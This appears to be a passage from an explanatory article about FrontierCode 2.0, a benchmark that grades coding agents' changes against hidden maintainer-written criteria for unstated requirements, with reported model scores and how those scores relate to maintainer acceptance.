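The central requirement in Huang's project was also settled, since researchers agreed long ago that machines running Paxos must never decide on different values. But during the work, Huang still had to decide how groups of machines replace each other, when to take snapshots and which failures to test. The theorem has no fault model, and feature requests do not change it.

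### Grading against requirements that nobody stated

Most requests to a programmer are much vaguer than Valiant's conjecture. A user describes a problem in a few sentences and expects the programmer to work out the rest from the existing code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) in October to test whether agents can do this. It grades their changes on whether a maintainer, someone who decides what goes into an open-source program, would accept them.

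Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task asks for a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions list the kinds of input on which the new version must agree with the original, and require it to be at least 5,000 times as fast. The agent can therefore check its results against the original and its speed against a fixed target. Cognition says that language models have become very good at tasks like this but still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints.

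FrontierCode's task descriptions are deliberately short. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first version, from June 2026, they were a third as long as those in the older benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, much as a human contributor would. It does not see the grading criteria, which more than 20 maintainers wrote for projects they look after. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task.

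A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that would make a maintainer reject it. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of all the criteria, which also cover matters such as test quality and whether the change stays within the scope of the request.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a closely related part of the code has the same bug as the part a user reports, anyone who understands the request would expect the agent to fix both, though the user reported only one. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has followed the instructions literally but left the program broken. Other unstated requirements include reusing code the project already has and writing tests that would catch a mistake.

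The benchmark thus tests an agent on unwritten requirements by having experts write them down and hiding the result from the agent. The 40 hours include time spent building and checking the tests, not just specifying the requirements. Even so, writing down what a maintainer knows about a single change appears to take a lot of work.

At its release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The share of changes that a maintainer would accept can be higher than these scores, because even an acceptable change can score less than 100%. Any change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, so an average of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the attempts met all the blocking criteria. If those attempts averaged 80%, about 61% of all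 attempts would have been acceptable.

The standard is also high for people. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding cases the original programmers had overlooked. In one review, an agent found a security hole in the adopted code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

A maintainer can grade an agent only on requirements that somebody has thought of, and the grading is fair only if the agent could infer those requirements from the request and the code. Before October 2025, a FrontierCode task based on DynamoDB's DNS automation would probably not have included a criterion about deleting the active plan, because the engineers who knew that code best had not thought of that requirement.
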